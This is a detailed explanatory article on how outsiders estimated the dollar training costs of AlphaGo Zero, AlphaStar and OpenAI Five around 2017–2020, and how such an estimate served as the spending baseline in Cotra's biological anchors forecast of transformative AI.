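# What the largest AI training runs of 2019 and 2020 cost, and how those estimates fed a forecast of AI spending

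## How the cost of a training run is estimated, and why a forecast needed one

The training cost of an AI model is what its developer pays for the computing that turns an untrained neural network into a working system. Around 2020, almost no developer published this cost for its largest models. Outsiders estimated it from the number of chips, the length of the run and the price of renting a chip, and their estimates for a single run differ by factors of four to more than twenty. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate when somebody could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Her projection of spending starts from the estimated cost of one of these runs, which produced AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II.

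### What a training run uses up

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set during training. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* describes training as trial and error on a massive scale. In his example, the network classifies a photograph as "dog" or "cat", and the training process compares that output with the right answer and adjusts the parameters slightly so that the network does better on similar photographs. A training run is one continuous process of this kind on many chips at once. The final training run is the one that produced the published model.

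The cost of every round comes from the arithmetic it takes. One FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of real numbers. The total number of operations in a run is its training compute, which for AlphaStar was roughly 10²³ FLOP, a 1 followed by 23 zeros. FLOP per second instead measures the speed of a chip.

Two kinds of chip did this work. GPUs, or graphics processing units, were first made to draw images on a screen, but they also suit neural networks, which repeat the same simple operations many times in parallel. The most important GPU here is Nvidia's V100. Google designed TPUs, or tensor processing units, and its labs, including DeepMind, use them to train models.

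No training run reaches the peak speed on a chip's data sheet, because data arrives from memory more slowly than the chip can process it, traffic between chips takes time, and some of the work does not divide evenly. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, collects the values that people were using. OpenAI assumed 33% in its 2018 analysis of training compute. The appendices to Cotra's report give guesses of 10% for a team that does not optimise hard and 25% for a large project that does. These values are somewhat low by present standards. Meta reported 38–43% for Llama 3.1, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026).

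There are two ways to find a run's total FLOP. If the developer has described the network and its data, one can count. Passing one example through a standard network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the corrections afterwards takes about twice as many again. That makes six per parameter:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples × passes over the data

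For a language model, an "example" here is a word or part of a word. The operation count can be too low by a factor of two, because some authors count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation.

If the developer has described only the hardware, one can estimate the training compute by multiplying chip-time by speed. Epoch AI's *Estimation* does this for ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained for roughly 2,500 V100-days (one V100-day is one V100 chip running for a day). The V100 has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second, so at an assumed utilisation of 30%, the total is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

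### From chips to dollars

Where a developer has stated how many chips it used and for how long, the cost follows directly:

cost = number of chips × hours × price per chip-hour

Where the only figure to hand is the training compute, one first has to work out how much of it a dollar buys:

FLOP per dollar = peak speed × utilisation × 3,600 ÷ price per chip-hour

cost = total FLOP ÷ FLOP per dollar

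The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) still use this arithmetic for recent Chinese models.

In an invented example, a training run needs 10²³ FLOP and uses chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which run at one-third utilisation and rent for $1 an hour each. Each chip performs 10¹⁴ × ⅓ × 3,600 = 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour, so a dollar buys 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The run needs about 833,000 chip-hours and costs about $0.83 million. A thousand chips would finish it in five weeks.

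These round numbers are close to those for a V100. Cotra assumed that chip rented for about $1 an hour, in a remark that Rose Hadshar quotes when comparing Cotra's inputs with those of a forecasting tournament. Newer chips give more FLOP per dollar. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) puts the rent of Nvidia's later A100 at $1.50 an hour and its utilisation at 40%, which gives about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar.

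Outsiders usually cannot see two of the inputs, utilisation and hourly rent. Lowering utilisation to 10% raises the estimated cost of the invented run from $0.83 million to $2.8 million. Raising the rent to $3 an hour, with utilisation back at one third, gives $2.5 million. Both changes together give $8.3 million, ten times the original figure, for the same run.

For this reason, a published count of chips and hours is better evidence of cost than a FLOP total. An estimator who has chip-hours doesn't need to know utilisation, because the rent is the same however poorly the chips perform. Utilisation also cancels out if the estimator derives FLOP from chip-hours and then converts the FLOP to dollars at the same utilisation. If the two steps use different values, the answer is off by the ratio between them.

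### Which price, and for how much of the work

The remaining input is the price of the chips, which can be calculated in three ways that give quite different results. The cloud price is the hourly rent a cloud company charges, with or without a discount. The amortised hardware cost is the chips' purchase price multiplied by the fraction of their working life that the run used. The outright purchase cost is the full price of all the chips, as though they had no use after the run.

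Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) assumes that a chip lasts two years, or 17,520 hours. If the invented chip sells for $10,000, each chip-hour costs about $0.57 and the run costs about $476,000, compared with $833,000 at the cloud price. Buying the thousand chips outright would cost $10 million.

Real models show gaps of about this size. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, found that cloud prices gave costs about twice as high, on average, as amortised hardware and energy did, and that buying the hardware outright cost roughly 10 to 100 times as much. Instead of using the two-year rule, they charge a run for the value the chips lose during it, at a rate that takes about 28% off the price in the first year. For the invented chips, bought new, that comes to roughly $307,000, before adding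 the servers, networking and electricity that they also count.

The right price to use depends on the question. The cost of buying the chips outright indicates how much capital a newcomer would need. Amortised cost is closer to what the run cost a developer that owned its chips. For such a developer, the list price of cloud rental is better read as an upper bound, since it includes the cloud company's profit.

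TPUs are hard to cost under any of these definitions except rental. Google rented some of them out but had never sold one when Cottier and colleagues were writing, so there was no purchase price to amortise. They made one estimate from Nvidia's manufacturing costs and another from the price of comparable GPUs. For the third-generation TPU, the first method gave about $2,600 a chip and the second about $10,700, and they used a value in between. Any hardware-based estimate for a DeepMind run depends on a similar choice.

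All of these sums cover only the final training run. The all-in project cost also includes experiments, failed runs, data and salaries. Cottier and colleagues estimated that a model's whole development takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run. For the four models they studied in detail, including GPT-3, research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the development cost, counting pay in shares.

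Final runs look even smaller as a share of a company's total spending on research compute. Denain and Wu estimate that they took 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. These figures need not contradict the lower multiples, because a company's research budget also pays for basic research and for models that it never releases, and an estimate for one model will probably leave most of that out. But a reader who compares one writer's estimate for a final run with another's for a whole project can mistake the difference in scope for a large disagreement.

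### Why developers seldom publish a price

This is partly because a run often has no single price to publish. A lab that owns its chips receives no bill for a particular run, so any figure it reported would depend on the accounting choices above. Labs that rent chips usually do so under private agreements. Nvidia does not publish suggested prices for its data-centre GPUs, and Epoch AI assumes that non-disclosure agreements cover what large customers pay. Competition presumably matters too, since knowing a training budget would help a rival guess a model's size and the method behind it.

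Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* asked researchers to state FLOP totals consistently because these often went unreported. Information about dollar costs was even scarcer.

One exception is *EngGPT2* (2026), the paper on a language model of that name, which gives a total of about 250,000 GPU-hours and a cost of €500,000. But the developers calculated that cost as an outsider would have, by multiplying the GPU-hours by an assumed average price of €2. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) still describes the training runs of 2026's flagship models as "largely opaque".

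### The forecast and its starting point

Cotra's biological anchors report compares, for each year, the compute required to train a transformative model with the compute that somebody could afford. Cotra infers the requirement from six hypotheses that tie it to biology, for instance to the computation that a human brain performs in growing up, or to that of all animal brains over the course of evolution, and she lets it shrink as algorithms improve. Affordable compute is the FLOP per dollar in that year multiplied by the willingness to spend, meaning the most that any actor would pay for the compute of one final training run. The probability for a given year is the chance that affordable compute has caught up with the requirement. Past trends can suggest how fast spending grows, but to turn a growth rate into dollars, Cotra also needed a baseline, the cost of the largest run at a known date,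 and no developer had published one. If the growth rate is held fixed, halving the baseline halves the affordable compute in every later year until spending reaches whatever ceiling the forecaster has set.

The baseline also depends on which runs existed when Cotra was writing. DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, in October 2017, and AlphaStar in 2019. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 followed in May 2020. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra says she worked on the report mainly between May 2019 and July 2020, so GPT-3 appeared late in that period. The report is dated July 2020. She posted it on the discussion forum LessWrong on 18 September as *Draft report on AI timelines*, and warned that its numbers were "very much in flux".

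AlphaGo Zero came out in 2017, before AlphaStar and GPT-3, but it may have cost more to train than either. Epoch AI estimated the training costs of 124 systems using the average price-performance of the GPUs on sale when each one came out. By this estimate, AlphaGo Zero cost more than GPT-3 and remained the most expensive training run on record for about four years, until the language model Megatron-Turing NLG passed it in late 2021. The estimate for AlphaGo Zero has an obvious weakness because it uses an average GPU price for a system that Epoch AI itself lists as trained on TPUs. Still, a forecaster looking for the most expensive run as of 2020 had good reason to consider AlphaGo Zero, since *Fermi estimate of future training runs*, which draws on the supplement to Cotra's report, lists it with AlphaStar and GPT-3 as the largest publicly documented runs at that time.

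## AlphaGo Zero: from $1.5 million to $35 million

AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go and learned by playing millions of games against itself. DeepMind used these games to train the neural network that chose its moves. Almost all of the computing went into playing the games, so the cost depends on how much hardware DeepMind used for them and for how long. DeepMind published only part of that information, and estimates for the main training run range from $1.5 million to $35 million.

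### Two runs and a missing number

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the October 2017 paper that introduced AlphaGo Zero, describes two training runs. One lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. The other started again from random play with a network twice as deep, lasted about 40 days and produced 29 million games. The 40-day run is the final training run because it yielded the strongest version, which beat AlphaGo Master, DeepMind's previous best program, by 89 games to 11. The three-day run counts as an experiment, and DeepMind used its network to tune the search settings for the longer run.

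To choose a move, AlphaGo Zero looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search. It follows one promising line of play until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, runs the network on that position to estimate who is winning, and uses the estimate to decide which line to follow next. During self-play it did this 1,600 times per move, which took about 0.4 seconds in total.

Self-play took about 500 times as much arithmetic as training the network on the finished games, even if training on a position takes three times as much as evaluating it. In the 40-day run, DeepMind updated the parameters 3.1 million times, using 2,048 positions each time, or 6.3 billion in all. If an average game lasts 211 moves, the self-play games contained about 6.1 billion moves, and each move needed 1,600 runs of the network.

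The paper lists 64 GPUs and 19 CPU servers for the small job, but it doesn't give the number of machines that played the games. It mentions a single machine with four TPUs, on which the finished program played its matches. That machine is easy to mistake for the training hardware. DeepMind (2017) put "4 TPUs" beside AlphaGo Zero in a chart of the power each version used, and Scientific American reported that the program's training involved four TPUs. A machine that makes one move every 0.4 seconds makes 648,000 moves in three days, enough for about 3,000 games, so four TPUs could not have played 4.9 million. A University of Alberta course page, *what we don't know*, lists the number and type of training machines among the open questions about the program.

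### Huang's reconstruction

Dan Huang worked out the missing number in *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018). Huang assumed that a game lasts 211 moves on average, that every self-play machine had four TPUs like the match machine, and that a TPU rents for $6.50 an hour, the rate Google quoted in March 2018. For the 3-day run, the calculation goes as follows:

- 4.9 million games × 211 moves × 0.4 seconds ≈ 414 million seconds of play
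- 414 million seconds ÷ 259,200 seconds in three days ≈ 1,595 machines
- 1,595 machines × 4 TPUs = 6,380 TPUs
- 6,380 TPUs × 72 hours × $6.50 ≈ $2.99 million

For the 40-day run, Huang assumed that a network twice as deep takes twice as long over each move, or 0.8 seconds. The run also included 5.9 times as many games, so the cost rises by a factor of 11.8, to $35.4 million. Huang estimated this as what an outsider would pay to repeat the experiment, and noted that Google's rental rate probably included a sizable profit margin.

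The number of machines does not affect the cost, because twice as many would have finished in half the time and cost the same to rent. The cost depends on the number of moves, the chip-time each one took and the price of that chip-time.

Most of Huang's assumptions about the games hold up fairly well. The doubled thinking time for the larger network is a guess, because Silver and colleagues give 0.4 seconds for self-play without distinguishing between the two networks. If the larger network was as fast as the smaller one, the 40-day run would have cost $17.7 million. But the 3-day run produced about 1.6 million games a day, and the 40-day run only 725,000. If DeepMind used roughly the same number of machines for both, each game took a little more than twice as long with the larger network, close to what Huang assumed.

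The average length of a game is also uncertain. AlphaGo Zero resigned most games that were clearly lost, which shortened them, but DeepMind turned resignation off in a tenth of games. If games averaged 250 moves instead of 211, the cost would rise by 18%. Huang also left out the test games. After every 1,000 training steps, DeepMind had the new network play 400 games against the best one so far, which comes to 1.24 million games over the 40-day run and adds about 4% to the cost. The 64 GPUs make little difference to the total, since they cost about $19,000 for 40 days at Huang's rate of $0.31 an hour each.

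### How many TPUs, and at what price

The assumption of four TPUs per machine is more doubtful. A few months before Huang, Modern Descartes' blog post *AlphaGo Zero* (2017) did almost the same calculation with rounder numbers: 5 million games, 250 moves a game and 0.4 seconds a move. That gives about 6,000 days of computing, completed in three days. The post counts one TPU for each move in progress, where Huang counts four, which gives about 2,000 TPUs. It adds that Aja Huang, a co-author of the DeepMind paper, had confirmed the number.

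At Huang's price, 2,000 TPUs for three days cost $936,000, less than a third of $2.99 million. The confirmation is second-hand and the post doesn't quote it, but it comes from someone in a position to know. Huang's figure of 6,380 TPUs assumes that self-play used the same hardware per game as a match. There is no strong reason to expect that, because using four chips on one game helps the program run faster in a match, while in self-play DeepMind could keep its chips busy by playing many games at once.

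Huang's estimate may also overstate the price. It charges $6.50 for each of the four TPUs in a machine, but according to AI Impacts' *2018 price of performance by Tensor Processing Units*, $6.50 paid for a "Cloud TPU", a unit of four chips with a combined peak speed of 180 trillion FLOP per second. If the machine's four TPUs were single chips, as press reports described them, the estimate charges for renting 16 chips when the machine had four.

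The rented chip also differed from the one DeepMind had used for self-play, which Epoch AI identifies as a first-generation TPU. Google started renting out TPUs in February 2018, four months after the paper appeared, so any hourly rate for AlphaGo Zero is a substitute for a price that did not exist at the time.

The table below combines the choices about chips and price. The rows with 2,000 TPUs assume that DeepMind also used that many for the longer run, which Modern Descartes does not address.

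| TPUs and rental price | 3-day run | 40-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Four TPUs per move, $6.50 each (Huang) | $2.99 million | $35.4 million |
| 2,000 TPUs in all, $6.50 each | $0.94 million | $12.5 million |
| Four TPUs per move, $6.50 for all four | $0.75 million | $8.8 million |
| 2,000 TPUs in all, $6.50 for every four | $0.23 million | $3.1 million |

### Counting operations instead

The FLOP total offers a way to test these figures, and it can be rebuilt from the design of the network. Each layer of the network computes 256 numbers for each of the 361 points on the board. Each number depends on a patch of three by three points with 256 values at each point. That takes 361 × 256 × 9 × 256, or about 213 million, multiplications, and as many additions, for 426 million FLOP per layer. The larger network had 80 such layers, so one run of it took about 34 billion FLOP. Then:

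29 million games × 211 moves × 1,600 runs × 34 billion FLOP ≈ 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP

This is very close to the 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP behind the published FLOP-based cost estimates.

The same arithmetic shows which rental price makes sense. The smaller network took about 17 billion FLOP per run, so a move took 1,600 times that, or 27 trillion FLOP, in 0.4 seconds, which is 68 trillion FLOP per second. A single rented chip was too slow, with a peak of 45 trillion. A full Cloud TPU of four chips could do it at 38% utilisation, which is ordinary. An outsider repeating the experiment in March 2018 would therefore have needed roughly one Cloud TPU, at $6.50 an hour, for each of Huang's machines. At that price the 40-day run would have cost about $9 million, as shown in the third row of the table.

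The $3.1 million in the last row is too low for anyone who rented chips. If DeepMind used only 2,000 chips, they must have done this work faster than the ones Google later offered to customers.

To estimate what the run cost DeepMind, Epoch AI divided the FLOP total by the number of FLOP that a dollar's worth of hardware performs over its working life. In 2017, a dollar spent on a typical GPU bought a peak speed of about 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. At 35% utilisation over a two-year working life, that comes to 2.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Dividing the run's 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP by this figure gives $1.5 million, the bottom of the range.

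According to Epoch AI, Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson started from the same FLOP total and got $2.8 million because they assumed 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. The two estimates differ only in the price of computing, so one can't be used to check the other's FLOP total.

A note in Cotra and Davidson's spreadsheet gives about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar for computing alone, used efficiently, and then proposes 10¹⁶ to allow for staff, failed experiments and waste. Their calculation uses 1.2 × 10¹⁷, and Epoch AI could not tell whether this was a mistake or the note was out of date. At 10¹⁶, their estimate for AlphaGo Zero would have been $34 million. That is close to Huang's figure but only weakly supports it, because it would cover the whole project's costs and the tenfold allowance is a guess.

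OpenAI's 2018 analysis of training compute gives a lower count for AlphaGo Zero, about 1,860 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so this is 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, a little under half the other figure. With this count, Epoch AI's method gives a cost of about $0.7 million, and Cotra and Davidson's gives $1.3 million. A twofold difference is not surprising, since Epoch AI allows for an error of that size in either direction in all its FLOP totals.

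The price is probably a larger source of error. Epoch AI's estimates roughly doubled when it used the prices of the GPUs that developers had trained on instead of the average for all GPUs. It then doubled them again to get an overall best guess, because other people's estimates were much higher. Applying both corrections to AlphaGo Zero raises the estimate from $1.5 million to about $6 million, with a 90% range from $1.2 million to $30 million. The second doubling deserves less weight here, because Huang's estimate was one of the higher ones that prompted it.

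### The $35 million that DeepMind's chief executive mentioned

DeepMind itself seems to have given the same figure before Huang published it. Epoch AI quotes a 2017 *Wired* article in which Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said the hardware that trained AlphaGo Zero cost up to $35 million. Epoch AI considered the article a fairly weak source because it gives no direct reference for the claim, but still gave it significant weight.

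Hassabis also gave a lower estimate of $25 million for hardware, according to Nature's *Self-taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go*. The article ties this figure to four TPUs, or more than $6 million per chip, so it presumably confuses the machine used to play matches with the hardware used for training. A total of $25 million to $35 million works out to $12,500 to $17,500 per chip for 2,000 TPUs, or $3,900 to $5,500 per chip for 6,380. Either range could be plausible for a chip and its share of the servers and networking, since Cottier and colleagues' two estimates for a later TPU are far apart.

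Both of Hassabis's figures seem to be the price of buying the hardware, whereas Huang calculated the price of renting it for 40 days. These prices need not agree. Renting one TPU for 40 days at $6.50 an hour costs $6,240, so renting and buying cost the same only if a TPU sells for about that much. If DeepMind had stopped after 20 days, Huang's estimate would have halved, but the purchase price would not have changed. Huang's hourly rate is probably too high, in which case the match depends on that error as well as on the length of the run. Epoch AI also thought the agreement was probably something of a coincidence.

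The purchase price also paid for work the hardware did after the run. The American Go Association's *DeepMind has yet to find out how smart its AlphaGo Zero AI* (2017) quotes Hassabis on why DeepMind had never found the program's limits: "We needed the computers for something else." Within two months of the paper, DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a successor that also played chess. Verdict reported that AlphaZero had learned chess with 5,000 of Google's AI chips.

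Epoch AI accepted that the hardware had other uses. It reasoned that, to justify the purchase, these uses probably took at least as much computing in total as AlphaGo Zero did. It concluded that the true cost was at least half of $35 million, or about $17 million, and that its own estimate of $1.5 million was probably too low.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the premise. If the other uses took at least as much computing as AlphaGo Zero, then AlphaGo Zero's share was at most half, which makes $17 million a ceiling. Epoch AI's usual accounting rule gives a much lower figure. Forty days is 5.5% of a two-year working life, and 5.5% of $35 million is $1.9 million, or $1.4 million using Hassabis's $25 million. The run would account for half of the purchase price only if the chips did just 80 days of useful work before DeepMind discarded them.

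A much higher share would make sense if DeepMind had bought the TPUs mainly for this project and kept them busy for months with runs it never described. *Wired* did refer to the development of the program, which may include such runs. They would be a reason to raise the estimate for the whole project, but they would not change the cost of the final run.

The amortised purchase price also supports the FLOP-based estimates. The amortised calculation uses the length of the run and what Hassabis said the hardware cost, while the FLOP-based one uses an operation count and the price of ordinary GPUs. Their results are within about 30% of each other. Neither includes electricity, and idle chip time would raise both. Still, a cost to DeepMind of a few million dollars fits the evidence better than $17 million or $35 million. An outsider renting TPUs would have paid more, probably around $9 million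 before any discount.

### An outlier for four years

Even at $1.5 million, AlphaGo Zero was far more expensive than anything else of its time. In Epoch AI's data, it lies 3.7 orders of magnitude above the trend, or about 5,000 times the cost of a typical notable system of late 2017. PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, cost twice as much by the same method but was only about 50 times above the trend, because typical costs had risen so much in between. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had also set cost records, but AlphaGo Zero's record lasted four years, and no earlier record had lasted much more than two.

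DeepMind spent much more on AlphaGo Zero than the task turned out to require. Jang (2026), in *Building AlphaGo from scratch*, points to KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street developed. By 2020, KataGo had cut the computing needed to train a very strong Go program from scratch by a factor of 40, although Jang is not certain that it is stronger than AlphaGo Zero. For a forecast of willingness to spend, this saving matters less than how much DeepMind was willing to spend in 2017 on a program that played a board game.

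AlphaGo Zero's four-year record depends on the estimate of its FLOP total. Epoch AI priced every system in the same way, so a general error in GPU prices would move all the costs together and leave their order unchanged, but an error in one system's FLOP total could change the order. With OpenAI's lower count, AlphaGo Zero would have cost about $0.7 million, the same as GPT-3 by this method, and its lead would have ended in May 2020. This matters when fitting a growth rate to the most expensive runs, because a very high point in 2017 makes later growth look slower.

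## AlphaStar and OpenAI Five: the game-playing systems of 2019

DeepMind disclosed much more about the hardware behind AlphaStar than it had about AlphaGo Zero, so nobody had to infer the number of machines. The main published estimates of its training cost are about $1 million and $3.2 million, and they differ mostly because they assume different prices for computing. In 2019 OpenAI also completed a comparable system, OpenAI Five, which plays the team video game Dota 2. OpenAI published the number of operations used to train it but not the cost. At the public prices of the time, OpenAI Five may well have cost more to train than AlphaStar.

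### Chips or boards

In StarCraft II, each player builds an economy and an army in real time, playing as one of three species, called races. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how AlphaStar learned the game. Its networks started by imitating human players from 971,000 recorded games, then improved by playing in what DeepMind called a league.

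The league trained 12 agents at once, each with its own neural network. Three of them, one per race, were the main agents that later played against humans online. The other nine were "exploiters", which trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. Each agent used 32 third-generation TPUs for 44 days:

12 agents × 32 TPUs × 44 days × 24 hours = 405,504 TPU-hours

The cost of those hours depends on whether "TPU" means a board or a single chip. Google rented out TPUs by the board, which TechTarget describes as holding four chips with two cores each, eight cores in all. A board cost $8 an hour in July 2020, according to Google Cloud's price page, *Cloud TPU*. *You Can Now Rent an Entire AI Supercomputer from Google Cloud* (Sverdlik, 2019) gives the same rate a year earlier, $32 an hour for 32 cores. At this rate, the run cost $3.24 million if each agent had 32 boards,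 or $0.81 million if each had 32 single chips at $2 an hour per chip.

According to the methods section of the DeepMind paper, each agent used 16 eight-core boards to choose moves in the games and another 128 cores, or 16 more boards, to adjust the network's parameters. At 32 boards per agent, the league's 12 agents ran on 384 boards, or 1,536 chips.

The Register's *Thought you were good at StarCraft?* (2019) made the same calculation when the paper came out and got $3,244,032. The article calls the 384 units "chips" at one point, but it counts eight cores in each and charges the price of a board, so the figure is right. It is what a member of the public would have paid at the standard rate. Google also offered lower ones:

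| Price per board-hour | Cost of the 44-day league |
|---|---|
| $8.00, on demand | $3.24 million |
| $5.04, with a one-year commitment | $2.04 million |
| $3.60, with a three-year commitment | $1.46 million |
| $2.40, preemptible | $0.97 million |

Google billed a commitment for its full term, so only a customer with other work for the boards would have effectively paid the lower rates of $5.04 or $3.60 for a 44-day run. Google could take back a preemptible board, which rented for $2.40, at any moment. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU pricing*, the preemptible rate applied only to single boards with no direct link to others. An outsider could probably have used such boards to choose moves, because each one served its own set of games, but the 16 boards that updated an agent's parameters had to work together. Renting half the boards at $2.40 and half at $8.00 would have cost $2.1 million.

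DeepMind presumably paid less than any customer, and the Register article assumes a steep discount. Epoch AI reasonably objects that a low internal price would ignore what Google had spent developing several generations of the chip. Cottier and colleagues derived two values for a third-generation TPU, about $2,600 and $10,700, which put the 1,536 chips at between $4.0 million and $16.4 million. Forty-four days is 6% of a two-year working life, so the league's amortised hardware cost is between $0.24 million and $0.99 million, excluding servers and electricity.

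### Where the figure of $1 million comes from

Cotra's estimate of about $1 million, which became the starting figure in the biological anchors report, rests on a FLOP total. A third-generation board has a peak speed of 420 trillion FLOP per second. At the commonly assumed utilisation of 33%, the league's total is:

405,504 hours × 3,600 seconds × 420 trillion × 0.33 ≈ 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP

Cotra used 1.3 × 10²³, which corresponds to 21% utilisation, within the range given in the report's appendices. This total must refer to boards, because single chips could have reached it only at 85% utilisation, far above what training runs achieve.

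AlphaStar's parameter count gives a poor estimate of its training compute, because the network applies the same parameters to every unit on the battlefield and to many parts of the map. The rule of six operations per parameter assumes that the network uses each parameter only once per game step. With 139 million parameters and about 50,000 steps per second for each agent, the rule gives 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP for the whole league, about a hundredth of the hardware-based figure. The true number of operations is much higher than the rule gives, but without a layer-by-layer count, the accuracy of the FLOP total depends on a guess about utilisation.

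Cotra then converted the total to dollars at 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar:

1.3 × 10²³ ÷ 1.2 × 10¹⁷ ≈ $1.08 million

This is a third of the list-price figure for the same work, mainly because Cotra used the V100 rent of about $1 an hour instead of the price of a TPU. At that rent, a dollar buys 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP of peak capacity on a V100, which is 2.4 times the 1.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP it buys on a TPU board at $8 an hour. The rest of the gap comes from assuming a slightly higher utilisation for the V100 than the AlphaStar total implies for TPUs.

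A dollar an hour was also a low price for a V100. In 2018, eWeek reported that Google charged $1.46 an hour on demand for the P100, the V100's predecessor. So the $1 million estimate already includes something like a bulk discount, while the $3.2 million estimate does not. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, quotes Cotra's 2022 judgement that large companies paid between a third and a half of the rental prices used in the 2020 forecast. That discount would lower the AlphaStar estimate to between $0.36 million and $0.54 million, within the range for amortised hardware.

 
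One million dollars is a reasonable guess at what the TPUs cost DeepMind, and $3.2 million is what they would have cost a stranger.

### A total twelve times too high

The Nature paper came out in October 2019. Before that, the main source on AlphaStar's hardware was DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the announcement in January of an earlier version that had beaten two professional players. It gives the length of that league as 14 days, "using 16 TPUs for each agent", and includes a chart of agents numbered up to 600. An early forum calculation combined these numbers:

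600 agents × 16 TPUs × 420 trillion FLOP per second ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

Because the league had grown to 600 over time, the calculation uses half of that, 300, as its average size. Over 14 days, this comes to 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost $20 million at Cotra's price of computing.

Most of those 600 agents were not training. As an agent improved, DeepMind saved frozen copies of it, which stayed in the league as opponents but did not train further. The October version produced almost 900 such players from 12 agents in training. The forum calculation also assumed that every TPU ran at its peak speed throughout.

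The cost of the January league is uncertain because the announcement doesn't give the number of agents that trained at once. If there were 12, as in October, the league took 64,512 board-hours and would have cost $0.52 million at list price. Another forum reader took the sentence to mean that the agents trained one after another on the same 16 TPUs, which would have cost $43,000. The wording allows that reading, though it is hard to reconcile with a league whose agents learned by playing each other.

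The error affected the estimated trend as well as the cost. The figure of 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP is 15 times OpenAI's count for AlphaGo Zero, and in the forum calculation it served as evidence that the computing used in the largest runs was still doubling every three and a half months. The October league, which was larger than the January one under any likely interpretation, took about 2,340 petaflop/s-days at 33% utilisation, only a quarter more than OpenAI's count for AlphaGo Zero two years earlier.

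### The processors that ran the games

A FLOP total for AlphaStar covers only the neural networks. StarCraft II itself is an ordinary computer program, which ran on ordinary processors, and neither the $1 million nor the $3.2 million includes them. For each agent, DeepMind kept 16,000 matches going at once on the equivalent of 150 processors with 28 cores each. That is 4,200 cores per agent and 50,400 for the league:

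50,400 cores × 1,056 hours ≈ 53 million core-hours

Google's pricing guide lists a small virtual machine with two virtual processors at $0.095 an hour. Two virtual processors normally share one physical core, so this is roughly the price of a core-hour. At that price, running the games would have cost $5.1 million, more than the TPUs.

However, DeepMind used preemptible processors, which can be withdrawn at any moment but suit this work because little is lost when a game stops halfway. Google discounted preemptible TPUs and GPUs by about 70%. If the same discount applied to processors, the games would cost $1.5 million, bringing an outsider's total for AlphaStar to about $4.8 million. That total excludes the imitation stage, because the 44 days cover only the league.

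The discount is an assumption, but OpenAI's experience suggests the result is about right. The processors that ran the games accounted for roughly 30% of the spending on OpenAI Five, and $1.5 million is 32% of $4.8 million. If game processors made up the same share of DeepMind's internal costs, a $1 million estimate for the TPUs implies about $1.5 million for the whole run.

### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five. OpenAI Five controlled a whole team with five copies of one network, and in April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) estimated that training up to that match took 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days, or 6.7 × 10²² FLOP, a third of the hardware-based total for AlphaStar. OpenAI measured the operations per training step with a software tool and multiplied by the number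 of steps, so the estimate did not require a guess about hardware utilisation.

The count of 770 petaflop/s-days covers only optimisation, the work of updating the parameters. OpenAI estimated that the GPUs doing this work accounted for about 30% of the cost. Another 30% went on a similar number of GPUs that ran the network to choose moves, 30% on the processors that simulated the games, and 10% on overheads. Pricing the optimisation compute alone therefore leaves out about 70% of the cost. The figure is also hard to compare with AlphaGo Zero's, which consists almost entirely of compute for choosing moves.

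A smaller run is a useful starting point for a dollar estimate. After the match, OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch, using 150 petaflop/s-days of compute and 512 optimisation GPUs. The paper gives the end date as 12 June 2019 in one passage and 12 July in another. July must be right, because the run began on 18 May and OpenAI changed its settings on day 42, which was after 12 June. If the GPUs ran for all 55 days, the total was about 676,000 GPU-hours.

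Each GPU then averaged 5.3 trillion FLOP per second. That would be normal for a P100, which peaks at about 10 trillion with standard 32-bit numbers and twice that with 16-bit ones. It would be only 4% of a V100's peak, so the GPUs were more likely P100s. OpenAI rented its machines from Google Cloud, where a P100 cost $1.46 an hour on demand and $0.43 preemptible.

The ten-month run used between 480 and 1,536 optimisation GPUs at different times. Multiplying Rerun's GPU-hours by the ratio of OpenAI Five's operation count to Rerun's gives 3.5 million GPU-hours for the full run. That averages about 800 GPUs over the 180 days OpenAI Five spent training, which is within the reported range. The table compares these GPU-hours with a FLOP-based estimate. Every row except the top one divides the optimisation cost by 0.3 to cover the whole system.

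| Method | Rerun | OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation FLOP at Cotra's price, nothing else | $0.11 million | $0.55 million |
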